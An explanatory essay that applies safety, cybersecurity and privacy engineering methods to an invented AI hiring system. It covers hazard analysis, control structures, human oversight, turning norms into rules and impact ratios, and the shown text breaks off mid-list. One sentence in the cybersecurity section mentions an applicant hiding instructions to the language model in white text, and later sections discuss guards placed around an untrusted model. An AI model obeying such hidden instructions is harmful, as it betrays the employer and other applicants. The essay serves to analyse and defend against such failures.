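# Sociotechnical control of AI systems: checking them against law and ethics with methods from privacy, cybersecurity and safety engineering

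## What the three fields do, and what it would mean to use their methods on AI

Sociotechnical control of an AI system means using technical, human and organisational measures together to keep the system within set limits. The limits may come from law, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring, or from an ethical standard that an organisation has adopted. Anyone who deploys an AI system under such limits has to work out how to show that the system obeys them. Engineers in safety, cybersecurity and privacy have faced similar problems with other computer systems for years, and they have methods for finding out how a system could go wrong and for convincing a sceptical outsider that it will not. It is much less clear whether those methods also work for AI, and for rules as loosely worded as most laws and ethical principles.

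In an invented example, an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year and uses an AI system to rank them. The system reads each CV and gives a recruiter a shortlist of 20 people for each vacancy. A software vendor built the system on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, which the vendor rents from an AI developer. Three rules apply. The system must not discriminate by sex or race, the employer and the vendor must use applicants' data only for hiring, and rejected applicants must be able to challenge the result.

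Better software alone cannot satisfy all three. A challenge needs a person to hear it, records to examine and a way to reverse the decision. Even discrimination can start outside the software. Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School describes a similar system in The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (2022). It ranks women's CVs lower because it predicts retention and promotion from past data, and the company has promoted fewer women. Kroll argues that raising the women's scores would leave the cause in place, and that the company has to find out why it promotes fewer women. That remedy is too slow to help a woman who applies this month, so the employer also needs a check on the ranking.

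Kroll's general point is that "sociotechnical systems require sociotechnical control". A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), a brief from the research institute Data & Society, criticises regulators on the same ground, because many of them concentrate on technical remedies, such as correcting the training data, and so treat responsibility as if it ended with the software.

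### What each field protects

Safety engineering protects people and their surroundings from harm that a system causes, mostly by accident. It is usually applied to systems such as aircraft controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices. An accident may happen because a part breaks or, in complex systems, because parts that all work as designed interact in a way nobody foresaw. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes safety as concerned with the harm a system might do to its environment, and security with the harm the environment might do to the system.

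Cybersecurity protects a system and the information in it, above all against attackers. It tries to prevent losses of confidentiality (someone reads data they have no right to), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (the system stops working for those who need it). An applicant who hides instructions to the language model in white text on a white page is attacking the ranking system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a wider view in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), which defines security as freedom from conditions that can cause unacceptable losses and includes human error and natural disasters among those conditions. NIST deliberately matched this wording to a common definition of safety, since a connected device that is open to attack is hardly safe.

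Privacy engineering protects people from problems that arise when organisations handle data about them, which can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson, 2025), a draft guide for organisations, gives the example of smart electricity meters that worked as intended but recorded household use in such detail that people could feel watched in their own homes. In the hiring example, a vendor that mined rejected applicants' CVs for a marketing product would break the rule on data use even without a break-in. Of the three fields, privacy engineering is the closest to the norms at issue. Anderson and colleagues count discrimination among the harms of data processing, and they warn that an organisation can comply fully with the law and still create problems for people.

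### Norms, requirements and the two kinds of checking

A norm is a legal or ethical rule or standard about how a system or its users ought to behave, such as "do not discriminate by sex". A requirement states what a system must do or avoid, precisely enough for someone to check. An engineer might derive from this norm the requirement that when two CVs differ only in the applicant's first name, their ranks must differ by at most one place (an invented figure).

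Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA describes validation as continually asking whether the product is the right one for its users and other stakeholders. A hiring system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the ranking system passes the first-name test on every pair of CVs but marks people down for career breaks. More women than men take such breaks to raise children, so women lose places on the shortlist, and the first-name test does not reveal it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot because it depends on judgement about the world outside the system.

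Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system meets its requirements. Making a model much more reliable does not by itself provide assurance, because developers may still have no grounds for stating how often it will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby use the word only when someone can defend a bound on how often the system will fail. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a defined harm or to a breach of a norm. A control is any measure that keeps a system within its limits, such as a filter that strips photographs from CVs, a recruiter who rereads a sample of rejected CVs, or a contract that forbids the vendor from changing the model without notice.

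### Eight steps from the environment to the assurance case

Engineers of critical systems put these activities in an order. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simplified version in eight steps, using an aircraft autopilot as their main example. The hiring examples below are invented.

1. Environment. Engineers describe the world in which the system will work. For an autopilot this covers the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people involved. For the ranking system it would cover the applicants, the recruiter, the vacancies and the employer's hiring history.
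2. System requirements. They state what the system is to do, mainly as effects on that environment, and leave open how it will do it. An autopilot must hold altitude within some range. The ranking system must put qualified people in front of the recruiter.
3. Hazard analysis. They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the aircraft pitching down without a command, or the order of the shortlist following applicants' sex.
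4. Safety requirements. They set constraints on the system and limits on how often it may fail. In civil aviation no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type.
5. Requirements validation. They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A remedy can create new hazards: a fire suppression system may itself fail. If the employer deletes all information about sex from its records, it may lose the means to find out whether women do worse.
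6. System specification. They describe how the system will work. Anyone who notices a new hazard while doing so reports it, and the team returns to the earlier steps.
7. Implementation and verification. They build the system and check that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. Some checks take place before use. Others run during use, through a monitor or guard, a simple and separately checked component that blocks an output when it breaks a rule.
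8. Assurance case. They assemble a structured argument, with its evidence, that all of this suffices for the stated use. Outsiders can challenge the argument, and an authority can use it to decide whether the system may enter service.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the checks are fairly elementary. Engineers review code, run tools that analyse it for errors, and test it, with very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it. Investigators have traced accidents to failures in requirements validation, often caused by a poor description of the environment, a missed hazard or a failing organisation. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, its designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

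Bloomfield and Rushby present this as a summary of the industry's experience, without a count of cases. That industry has already mastered verification, so its experience gives no reason to think verification is easy elsewhere. The warning about priorities does carry over, since an employer could spend its whole budget on running the first-name test without checking whether first names were the problem.

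### Which steps become hard for AI

Verification in aviation works because engineers understand the software they are checking. Engineers understand much less about a machine learning system, because it learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that developers write. Nobody can say in detail how it will arrive at a given result. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that specification and verification (steps 6 and 7) are difficult for AI systems in general.

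Steps 1 to 5 are hard to carry out for general-purpose models, also called foundation models. Their developers intend them as components for a wide range of applications, so during development there is no particular environment to describe or set of hazards to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby assign those steps to the companies that build applications on the model.

The ranking system has both difficulties, and they affect different organisations. The employer and the vendor know the vacancies, the applicants and the law, so they can carry out the first five steps, but they know very little about how the model works internally. The AI developer can study the model's internals, but does not know that an employer is using it to sort CVs or what the employer's past hiring looked like. None of them can complete all eight steps alone.

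Many AI developers try to make the model itself trustworthy through training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the pursuit of "safe AI" and think it provides little credible assurance. They prefer "safe use of AI", in which engineers treat the model as an untrusted part and place checks around it. They concede that this approach has a problem when a language model performs most of a system's functions, as in the ranking system, because the outside check will probably need AI too. In their longer report, they also accept that both approaches have merit and that real systems will mix them.

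### What the methods rely on

In their own fields, the methods of privacy, cybersecurity and safety engineering depend on seven conditions: a bounded system, a checkable requirement, known ways of failing, evidence strong enough for the claim, independent checkers with access, controlled change, and someone obliged to act on the findings. An aircraft engineer can take most of these for granted.

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. A bounded system in this sense has a definite extent and use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes the same limit in its definition of assurance, which covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope". The boundary must also be wide enough. A study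 of the ranking software that left out the recruiter would miss what the recruiter does with the list.

Verification needs a requirement that can be checked. The computer scientist Peter Neumann, whom NIST quotes, held that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only to the extent that the requirements are well defined, sufficiently complete and can be evaluated accurately. Kroll doubts that legal compliance can meet this standard. In the essay for The Regulatory Review, he treats compliance, like safety, as a judgement about a system's performance in general, which no specific test can settle. But he also observes that security engineers face the same difficulty. A successful attack proves that a program has a weakness, but no test can prove that it has none, so engineers make that case from the program's design. Neumann's condition may therefore be less strict than it looks, provided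 that the system's design allows that kind of argument.

Hazard analysis draws on experience of how similar systems have failed. When a system does something new, engineers have less of this experience, so they also use prototypes and simulations, which are still incomplete. They have a shorter history of failures to study for language models that rank people than for aircraft.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, as rough and speculative values, that weak assurance might support a failure rate of one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million and strong assurance one in a billion. Testing alone cannot demonstrate the last of these, because showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. Engineers close the gap with near-complete knowledge of how the system works, which they lack for a language model.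 A hiring system may not need a failure rate anywhere near as low as an aircraft's, but somebody still has to choose a rate and defend it.

Critical industries also require some separation between the people who build a system and the people who verify it, and how much depends on the stakes. This separation is of little use if the verifiers lack access. An outside examiner who can only submit CVs and read the resulting ranks learns far less than one who can see the vendor's instructions to the model and the employer's records.

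Evidence about a system also applies only to the version and setting it came from. NASA tells engineers who reuse a product in a different system not to rely on its record from the original application. If the AI developer replaces the model behind the ranking system, last year's tests were done on a product that the employer no longer uses.

Finally, findings have to reach someone who is required to respond. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and rejects the common view that they were freak accidents. People knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. In commercial aviation, the law requires operators to report incidents promptly, investigators examine them, and the regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet. In the hiring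 example, a monthly chart might show women ranking lower and lower on the shortlists, but the shortlists will keep going out unless someone has the duty and the authority to stop them.

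## Deciding what the system is and who controls it

Anyone checking the ranking system first has to decide what belongs to it. An examiner could test the language model alone, the vendor's software with the model inside it, or the employer's whole way of choosing people, including the recruiter. The results can differ. Suppose the language model treats men's and women's CVs alike in every test its developer runs, and the vendor then instructs it to prefer applicants without career breaks. The shortlists disadvantage women, although nobody has changed the model.

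The rule in the example forbids discrimination in hiring, but a language model does not hire anyone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes a similar point about software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the predictions until they satisfy some measure of fairness, but police officers still decide what to do with them. Biased policing can then produce more arrests in neighbourhoods where there are already too many, and data from those arrests may go into the next version of the model.

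Checks should therefore cover the deployed system together with the people and organisations that run it. That list could be endless, so safety engineers keep it manageable by asking who controls what.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out this approach in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). It starts from constraints, which state what the system must never do, such as let two aircraft come closer than a set distance. An accident happens when the system does not adequately enforce its constraints. Engineers had traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures, and tried to prevent them with more reliable parts or with barriers between one failure and the next.

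A controller is a device, person or organisation that enforces a constraint. It issues control actions, such as commands, rules or approvals, and receives feedback about their effect. It also needs a representation of what it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current temperature and the target. An oil refinery manager needs a much more detailed one, which covers the condition of the safety equipment and the training of the staff.

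Many accidents happen because the process model does not match reality. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* wrongly believed its doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave its mooring. Leveson lists four ways control can go wrong as a result. The hiring examples are invented.

1. The controller gives an unsafe command. The vendor instructs the language model to mark down career breaks.
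2. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. Women's share of the shortlists falls for months, and nobody suspends the system.
3. The controller gives a suitable command too early or too late. The recruiter rereads a sample of rejected CVs after the employer has filled the vacancy.
4. The controller stops too soon or carries on too long. The vendor watches the rankings closely for a month after launch and then stops.

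A good command can also fail because nobody carries it out, as when the employer tells recruiters to reread rejected CVs but gives them no time to do it. STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, checks each control action in a system for these four faults.

### From the regulator down to the language model

Most systems have several layers of controllers, each with authority over the one below. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) draws these layers as a diagram, with commands running down and feedback running up. It reports that drawing the diagram alone can expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the information to choose commands well. The table below describes the controllers, commands and feedback in the invented ranking system. The language model, which ranks the CVs, is below all of these controllers.

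| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it gets | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The employer, through rules, investigations and penalties | Complaints from applicants | Complaints from people who never learn that software ranked them |
| Employer | The recruiter, through hiring policy, and the vendor, through the contract | Time and cost of filling each vacancy, and how new staff perform | How the rejected applicants would have performed |
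| AI developer | The language model, through training and updates | Its own test results and general usage figures | The fact that anyone uses the model to rank applicants |
| Vendor | The language model, through written instructions and settings | The rankings, and complaints from recruiters | Whom the employer hired, and notice of changes to the model |
| Recruiter | The choice of whom to interview | Twenty names in order | The other CVs, and the reasons for the order |

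The employer's feedback gap is the hardest to close. If the system rejects good candidates, the employer sees only that the people it did hire are satisfactory, and concludes that the ranking works. Leveson states the general principle that a control system never performs better than its measuring channel. The employer could get some of the missing feedback by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked candidates.

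Applicants could supply more of this information. Dobbe uses Leveson's model to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of the families fell into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the process model should have included the effects of a false accusation on a family, and that the authorities would then have seen the need for constraints against it, including a proper way for families to contest the accusation. In the hiring example, the applicants' right to challenge a rejection serves a similar purpose, because the employer learns from each successful challenge about an error it could not find in its own figures.

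Gaps also open where several organisations share control. The United States lost a Milstar satellite because of a typing error in a data file for the launch rocket's computer. Each testing group assumed that another had tested the software with the actual file, and none had. Similarly, the employer may assume that the vendor has tested the rankings for sex discrimination, while the vendor assumes that the AI developer has.

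### When every part works

The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and its software shut off the descent engines when it received their signal. The legs normally produced a false signal as they unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software therefore shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas consider this a flaw in the design of the whole system, because no component had failed.

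Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers regularly confuse the two levels, component and system. The "AUC" in their title stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model tells one class of cases from another. They accept that responsible design needs good scores for accuracy, bias and robustness. But these scores measure a component, and a system can do harm however well its components score. For example, a more accurate classifier may make surveillance more effective. They draw six lessons from past disasters, mostly about organisations.

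1. Organisations underestimate risk. A US healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Because less money goes on Black patients with the same conditions, the model underrated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias.
2. Incentives push safety work aside. Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem of the 737 MAX under business pressure.
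3. Constant haste uses up safety margins. The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after it had cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to get the ship back into service.
4. Bad news does not reach the people who could act on it, or they reject it. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The response was to change the assumptions in the risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
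5. Safe components do not make a safe system.
6. Organisations push difficult decisions down to operators and then blame them for the outcome.

Several of these were present at Chernobyl. The Soviet leadership had demanded that nuclear plants be built faster, and the industry played down their design flaws. On the night of the accident, the plant postponed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their quotas. The delay left the late shift with a reactor in a dangerous state, which the shift did not recognise. The operators insisted afterwards that they had followed procedure. Engineers had also made apparently minor changes to the control rods and documented those changes poorly.

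Kroll and colleagues chose these cases because they ended badly. Many organisations rush their work or discourage bad news without causing a disaster, and nobody can say how much each factor raises the risk without counting those organisations too. The lessons still help examiners decide where to look. An examiner of the ranking system could ask whether anyone at the vendor has ever delayed a release over a test result, and who at the employer saw the worst result of the past year.

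### Approving the aircraft, and what that means for a model

Aviation authorities approve software only as part of a particular aircraft, because software cannot hurt anyone until it is connected to something, and a program that is harmless in one machine can be disastrous in another. For example, the European rocket Ariane 5 reused inertial reference software, which tracks a rocket's motion, from its predecessor, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, which broke an assumption built into the software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

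According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the successful use of the 737 MAX's new subsystem in a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, was sufficient evidence that it was safe. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

A general-purpose language model that a developer rents out as a component is in much the same position as that subsystem. A vendor who uses the developer's test results to support a claim about ranking CVs has to argue that the test conditions were similar enough to those in which the model will rank CVs. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to concentrate on the deployed system, whose specific purpose lets engineers work out how dependable it has to be.

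The developer still has to share information with the companies that build on its model. Leveson points out that aircraft manufacturers must tell their customers which operating conditions their safety analysis assumed. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly want companies that build on a model to have access to the evidence about it and to be able to attach their own checks. In the hiring example, the vendor would need to know whether the AI developer had tested for sex bias only on CVs in English.

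Even a whole aircraft can be too narrow a boundary for the system. Kroll and colleagues quote the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who traces the crash of Air France flight 447 mainly to the interaction between the pilots and the automation. No certification covered that interaction. The pilots took most of the blame because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised.

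### The recruiter as a safeguard

Elish calls people in this position the "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for a failure they may have had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Kroll and colleagues apply the term to the safety driver of an Uber test car that struck and killed a person with a bicycle in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise the victim, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. People make poor backups for automation because someone who only watches becomes complacent and loses track of the situation.

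An employer can't answer every complaint about the ranking by saying that its recruiter makes the final choice, because the recruiter may not have enough control. Leveson gives four conditions for control, which Dobbe restates for AI. A controller needs a goal, the power to act, the ability to observe the process and a model of it. Dobbe adds that a human controller also needs to understand how the AI behaves. The recruiter in the invented example may want a fair shortlist and have the authority to change it, but can't observe anyone outside the top 20.

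Recent experiments suggest that even a fair-minded person can be a weak check on a biased AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations. The participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, as the University of Washington reported in *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). They chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they worked alone or with a neutral AI. With a racially biased AI, they adopted its preferences and picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models. HR Dive quotes Wilson as saying that unless the bias was obvious, "people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

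These participants showed no racial preference of their own, so choosing unbiased recruiters would not have solved the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, and better machines may make it worse. In an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with help from a high-quality AI, and benefited more from a poorer one.

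Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list, search the database themselves, or do both. The search results hid names, photographs and gender.

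Kaya and Bogers measured fairness as the rate at which available women were selected, divided by the rate for men:

ratio = P(selected | woman, available) / P(selected | man, available)

A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means women were selected less often. The table gives the average ratios over 27 months.

| Group of candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, for jobs where recruiters used the list | 0.71 |
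| People whom recruiters contacted from that list | 0.79 |
| People whom they then found through their own searches | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted for those jobs | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted for jobs where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

The recruiters narrowed the gap but did not close it. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI do better together than either does alone. Their evidence is weaker for the comparison with people alone, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 over AI alone is firmer, since both figures come from the same vacancies. Neither figure is adjusted for qualifications, so they do not establish how much of the remaining gap was discrimination.

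The Danish study and the American experiment differ in too many ways to explain their different results. One was about sex and the other about race, and the Danish recruiters were doing their ordinary jobs. But the Danish recruiters, unlike the recruiter in the invented example, could search for people outside the AI's list, and those searches produced the highest ratio of all.

Laws that require human oversight can easily miss this difference. Dobbe reports that when the European Commission proposed such a requirement in 2021, Amba Kak and Ben Green warned that similar requirements had given only shallow protection. They feared that oversight would become a rubber stamp for harmful systems and make it unclear who was responsible. Factory safety offers a partial remedy. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 writer who recommended machine guards that made it physically impossible for a worker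 to continue without taking the safety step. Similarly, the ranking software could withhold each shortlist until the recruiter had opened, say, ten CVs from outside it. The recruiter would then have to open those CVs, but might still not read them carefully.

### What belongs to the model, and where the boundary should stop

Some risks come from the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of someone who uses an AI research tool to learn how to make a biological weapon. The tool works perfectly, and the danger comes from what it can do. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University summarises the case for addressing such risks in the model. Measures taken during training or before release can reduce misuse in every later application, and some outputs are harmful in any setting, so it is most efficient to deal with them once, in the model. Testers can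 check whether a model gives usable instructions for a weapon without knowing anything about employers or recruiters.

The essay describes many of the opposing arguments as compelling. Critics say that restrictions on models hold back useful applications and do little to prevent harm. That objection is stronger for discrimination in hiring, which depends heavily on the setting, than for weapons knowledge. Even for discrimination, testing the model alone can be worthwhile. If the model scores the same CV lower under a woman's name, every vendor who uses it for hiring has reason to worry. Even if the model passes, each vendor still has to test its own system.

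A boundary can also be too wide. Schools, childcare and the wider labour market influence who gets a job, but nobody could verify a system that included them. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts over which the designers have some control. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the position of the nearest city. By this rule, the employer's own promotion practices fall inside its boundary. A shortage of women among engineering graduates falls outside, in the environment, but the employer still has to allow for it. The vendor controls less than the employer and would draw a smaller boundary, so examining the vendor's product cannot replace examining the employer's hiring.

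Not every question needs the whole structure. Leveson recommends first identifying hazards for the system as a whole, then concentrating on the parts that matter for each one. To check the rule that applicants' data may be used only for hiring, an examiner could ignore promotions and follow the CVs from the employer to the vendor and then to the AI developer. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detail an analysis contains, the more easily people take it for proof that the system is safe, although it covers only what the analysts chose to put inside the boundary.

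## Turning a law or an ethical rule into something that can be checked

Once an examiner knows what belongs to the ranking system, each norm has to become a requirement that somebody can check. Few norms are written that way, and none of the three in the hiring example contains a number, a deadline or a test.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance what counts as compliance, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. A standard usually relies on a word like "reasonable" and leaves someone to judge compliance from the circumstances. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a grocery store with a spill on its floor. The law requires the store to take reasonable care, rather than to clean up the spill within a fixed time such as three minutes. Reasonable care may mean something different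 on a quiet morning than on a crowded Saturday.

Knowing what people usually do does not settle what is reasonable, because usual practice may be poor. Patel and colleagues describe a survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who asked more than 200 people about 13 legal situations, such as a delay to a building project. The delay they thought reasonable fell between those they thought average and ideal. An employer that knew how quickly every other employer answers complaints would still not know how quickly it should reasonably answer them.

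Legislators can't write a deadline for every kind of spill unless they foresee every kind. With a standard, they leave that work to a court, which hears one dispute after the event with all its facts. The decision then guides later cases, and the law becomes more complete as precedents accumulate. But the store learns only afterwards whether it complied, and an engineer who has to verify a system before release can't wait for a ruling.

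Even with a rule, it can be unclear which cases it covers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on how language models handle contested words, uses the old legal puzzle of whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers an ambulance. In the hiring example, it is unclear whether "use the data only for hiring" allows the vendor to use last year's CVs to improve its ranking software.

Organisations commonly get round the problem by adopting a stricter rule of their own. If the law entitled applicants to an answer within a reasonable time, the employer could promise one within ten working days (an invented figure) and verify that it keeps the promise. Judging whether ten days is reasonable is part of validation, and a court may eventually disagree with the employer's judgment.

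Some of what an employer wants can't be checked with a yes-or-no test. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) model norms as constraints that conduct either meets or breaks, and values as goals that it serves to varying degrees. The system then looks for the best option among those that meet the constraints. The employer wants the strongest candidates, but it may not discriminate even a little to get a slightly stronger shortlist.

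Sileno and Zurek also point out that a designer must choose a default, either accepting everything that no norm forbids or accepting only what a norm allows. The ban on discrimination works in the first way and the limit on data use in the second. That makes data use easier to check, because an examiner can compare a log of the vendor's actions against a short list of permitted uses.

### Five stages from principle to rule

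*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-stage method for turning broad principles into rules that software can check. Its example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta at home and calls for help in an emergency.

1. Capabilities. The team lists what the robot can perceive and do. Some abilities raise new questions, as when a camera that detects falls also films visitors. Some norms call for new abilities. If the robot can tell that someone is unwell, it also needs a way to fetch help.
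2. Rules. Ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users agree on principles and find something practical to stand in for each. For respect for a person's autonomy, the stand-in is the person's spoken assent. They then write rules in a fixed form: when an event happens, the robot does something within a time limit, unless an exception applies.
3. Consistency. Software translates the rules into logic and searches for rules that contradict or duplicate each other. It also looks for harms that no rule prevents, and for rules so strict that the robot can't do its job.
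4. Building. Engineers use the rules to label training data and to build guards that constrain the robot while it runs.
5. Verification. Software checks a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one design the robot was slow to drop its cooking task when the user fell, and the software produced a sequence of events in which help was called too late.

The team can go back to an earlier stage at any point. If it cannot complete a stage, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues consider that a good result because it keeps a robot that would violate norms out of people's homes.

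The exceptions need particular care. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, examine a rule for a robot in a nursing home. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. In logic this becomes three separate instructions:

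- asked and dressed → open
- asked, undressed and not distressed → do not open, and explain
- asked, undressed and distressed → open

Troquard and colleagues pair each "unless" with an "in which case", because "unless" alone doesn't specify what happens when the exception applies. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that Ana attends if she is elsewhere, but if she is in Rome, she might still attend remotely. People fill in the missing case without noticing, which a program can't do.

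### A fall and a fire

Two of the cooking robot's rules look sensible separately but can conflict. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When the user is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. The table shows a case in which the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later.

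| Minute | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and refuses help | No call before minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | A call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The deadline for the fire passes | The robot has broken one rule or the other |
| 4 | The ban on calling ends | The robot may call, a minute late for the fire |

If the alarm sounds at minute 3 instead, the deadline is minute 5, and the robot can obey both rules by calling just after minute 4. The rules contradict each other only when the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. A tester who tried falls and fires separately would never find this contradiction, but the software in stage 3 can because it compares the rules.

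Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban from four minutes to one. The robot in the table could then call between minutes 1 and 3, but the shorter ban also weakens the refusal of everyone who falls when there is no fire. Another repair would keep the four minutes and add an exception for smoke, and their description of the robot's guards gives the alarm priority. Software can find the contradiction, but people have to choose the repair because they must decide how much weight a refusal deserves.

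The software also found a rule that was too strict. The robot needed the user's assent to call for help, so it could never call when the user was unconscious. In the repaired rule, a lack of assent blocks the call only if the user is responsive. The team therefore has to go back to its list of capabilities and add a way for the robot to test responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

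The applicants' right to challenge a rejection suits this method well because it consists of events and deadlines. Suppose one rule gives applicants 60 days to challenge a rejection, and another, written to protect their privacy, requires rejected CVs to be deleted after 30 days (both figures are invented). If an applicant complains on day 45, the evidence will already be gone. Two departments could easily write these rules without comparing them.

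The method does not guarantee that the rules are right. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that people interpret values differently, and that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient. Their example shows that software can catch contradictions in a small set of rules, but it does not test whether another group of lawyers, ethicists and users would have written similar rules.

### Discrimination as a ratio

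Discrimination is harder to write as a rule about events. A shortlist with 6 women out of 20 may be fair, and discrimination often shows only across many shortlists. The usual starting point in the United States is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Kaya and Bogers used a similar ratio for the Danish recruiters.

Suppose that the applicants whose sex the employer knows include 1,000 men, of whom the system shortlists 300, and 800 women, of whom it shortlists 176 (all invented). Then:

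impact ratio = (176 / 800) / (300 / 1,000) = 22% / 30% = 0.73

In 1978 guidelines, US federal agencies said they would generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The employer's ratio of 0.73 is below that threshold. New York City's audit law for hiring software also uses impact ratios.

Under the federal statute on employment discrimination, the employer can respond to that result by arguing that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can then try to show that a less harmful method would have worked as well. Both points have to be decided on evidence other than the ratio.

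The ratio can also mislead when the numbers are small. If the system shortlists 3 of 10 men and 2 of 9 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.74, and one more woman on the shortlist would raise it to 1.11. With 1,800 applicants, a gap as large as the employer's would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Men and women may also have applied for different jobs. Suppose the system shortlists 40% of applicants for engineering posts and 20% for office posts, regardless of sex. If 500 men and 80 women apply for engineering posts, and the other 500 men and 720 women apply for office posts, it shortlists 300 men and 176 women. The ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's is then 0.73 overall, although it is 1 for each kind of job. An examiner should therefore calculate the ratio for each kind of job as well as for the whole employer.

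A ratio above 0.80 does not prove that the employer complied with the law either. Rejecting one woman because she is a woman is unlawful whatever the totals are. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court also held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step earlier in the process. If the recruiter compensated for a biased ranking by adding women to each shortlist by hand, the ranking could still be challenged.

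The four-fifths line is thus a rule of thumb for a first check before applying the legal standard. European Union law has no equivalent number. The test is whether a practice puts one sex at "a particular disadvantage", and courts decide how large a difference that takes.

### Fairness measures that conflict

The impact ratio counts who gets onto the shortlist and ignores whether they can do the job. Other measures compare the system's mistakes. They use four quantities, which an examiner works out separately for men and women:

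- p, the base rate: the share of applicants who are suitable
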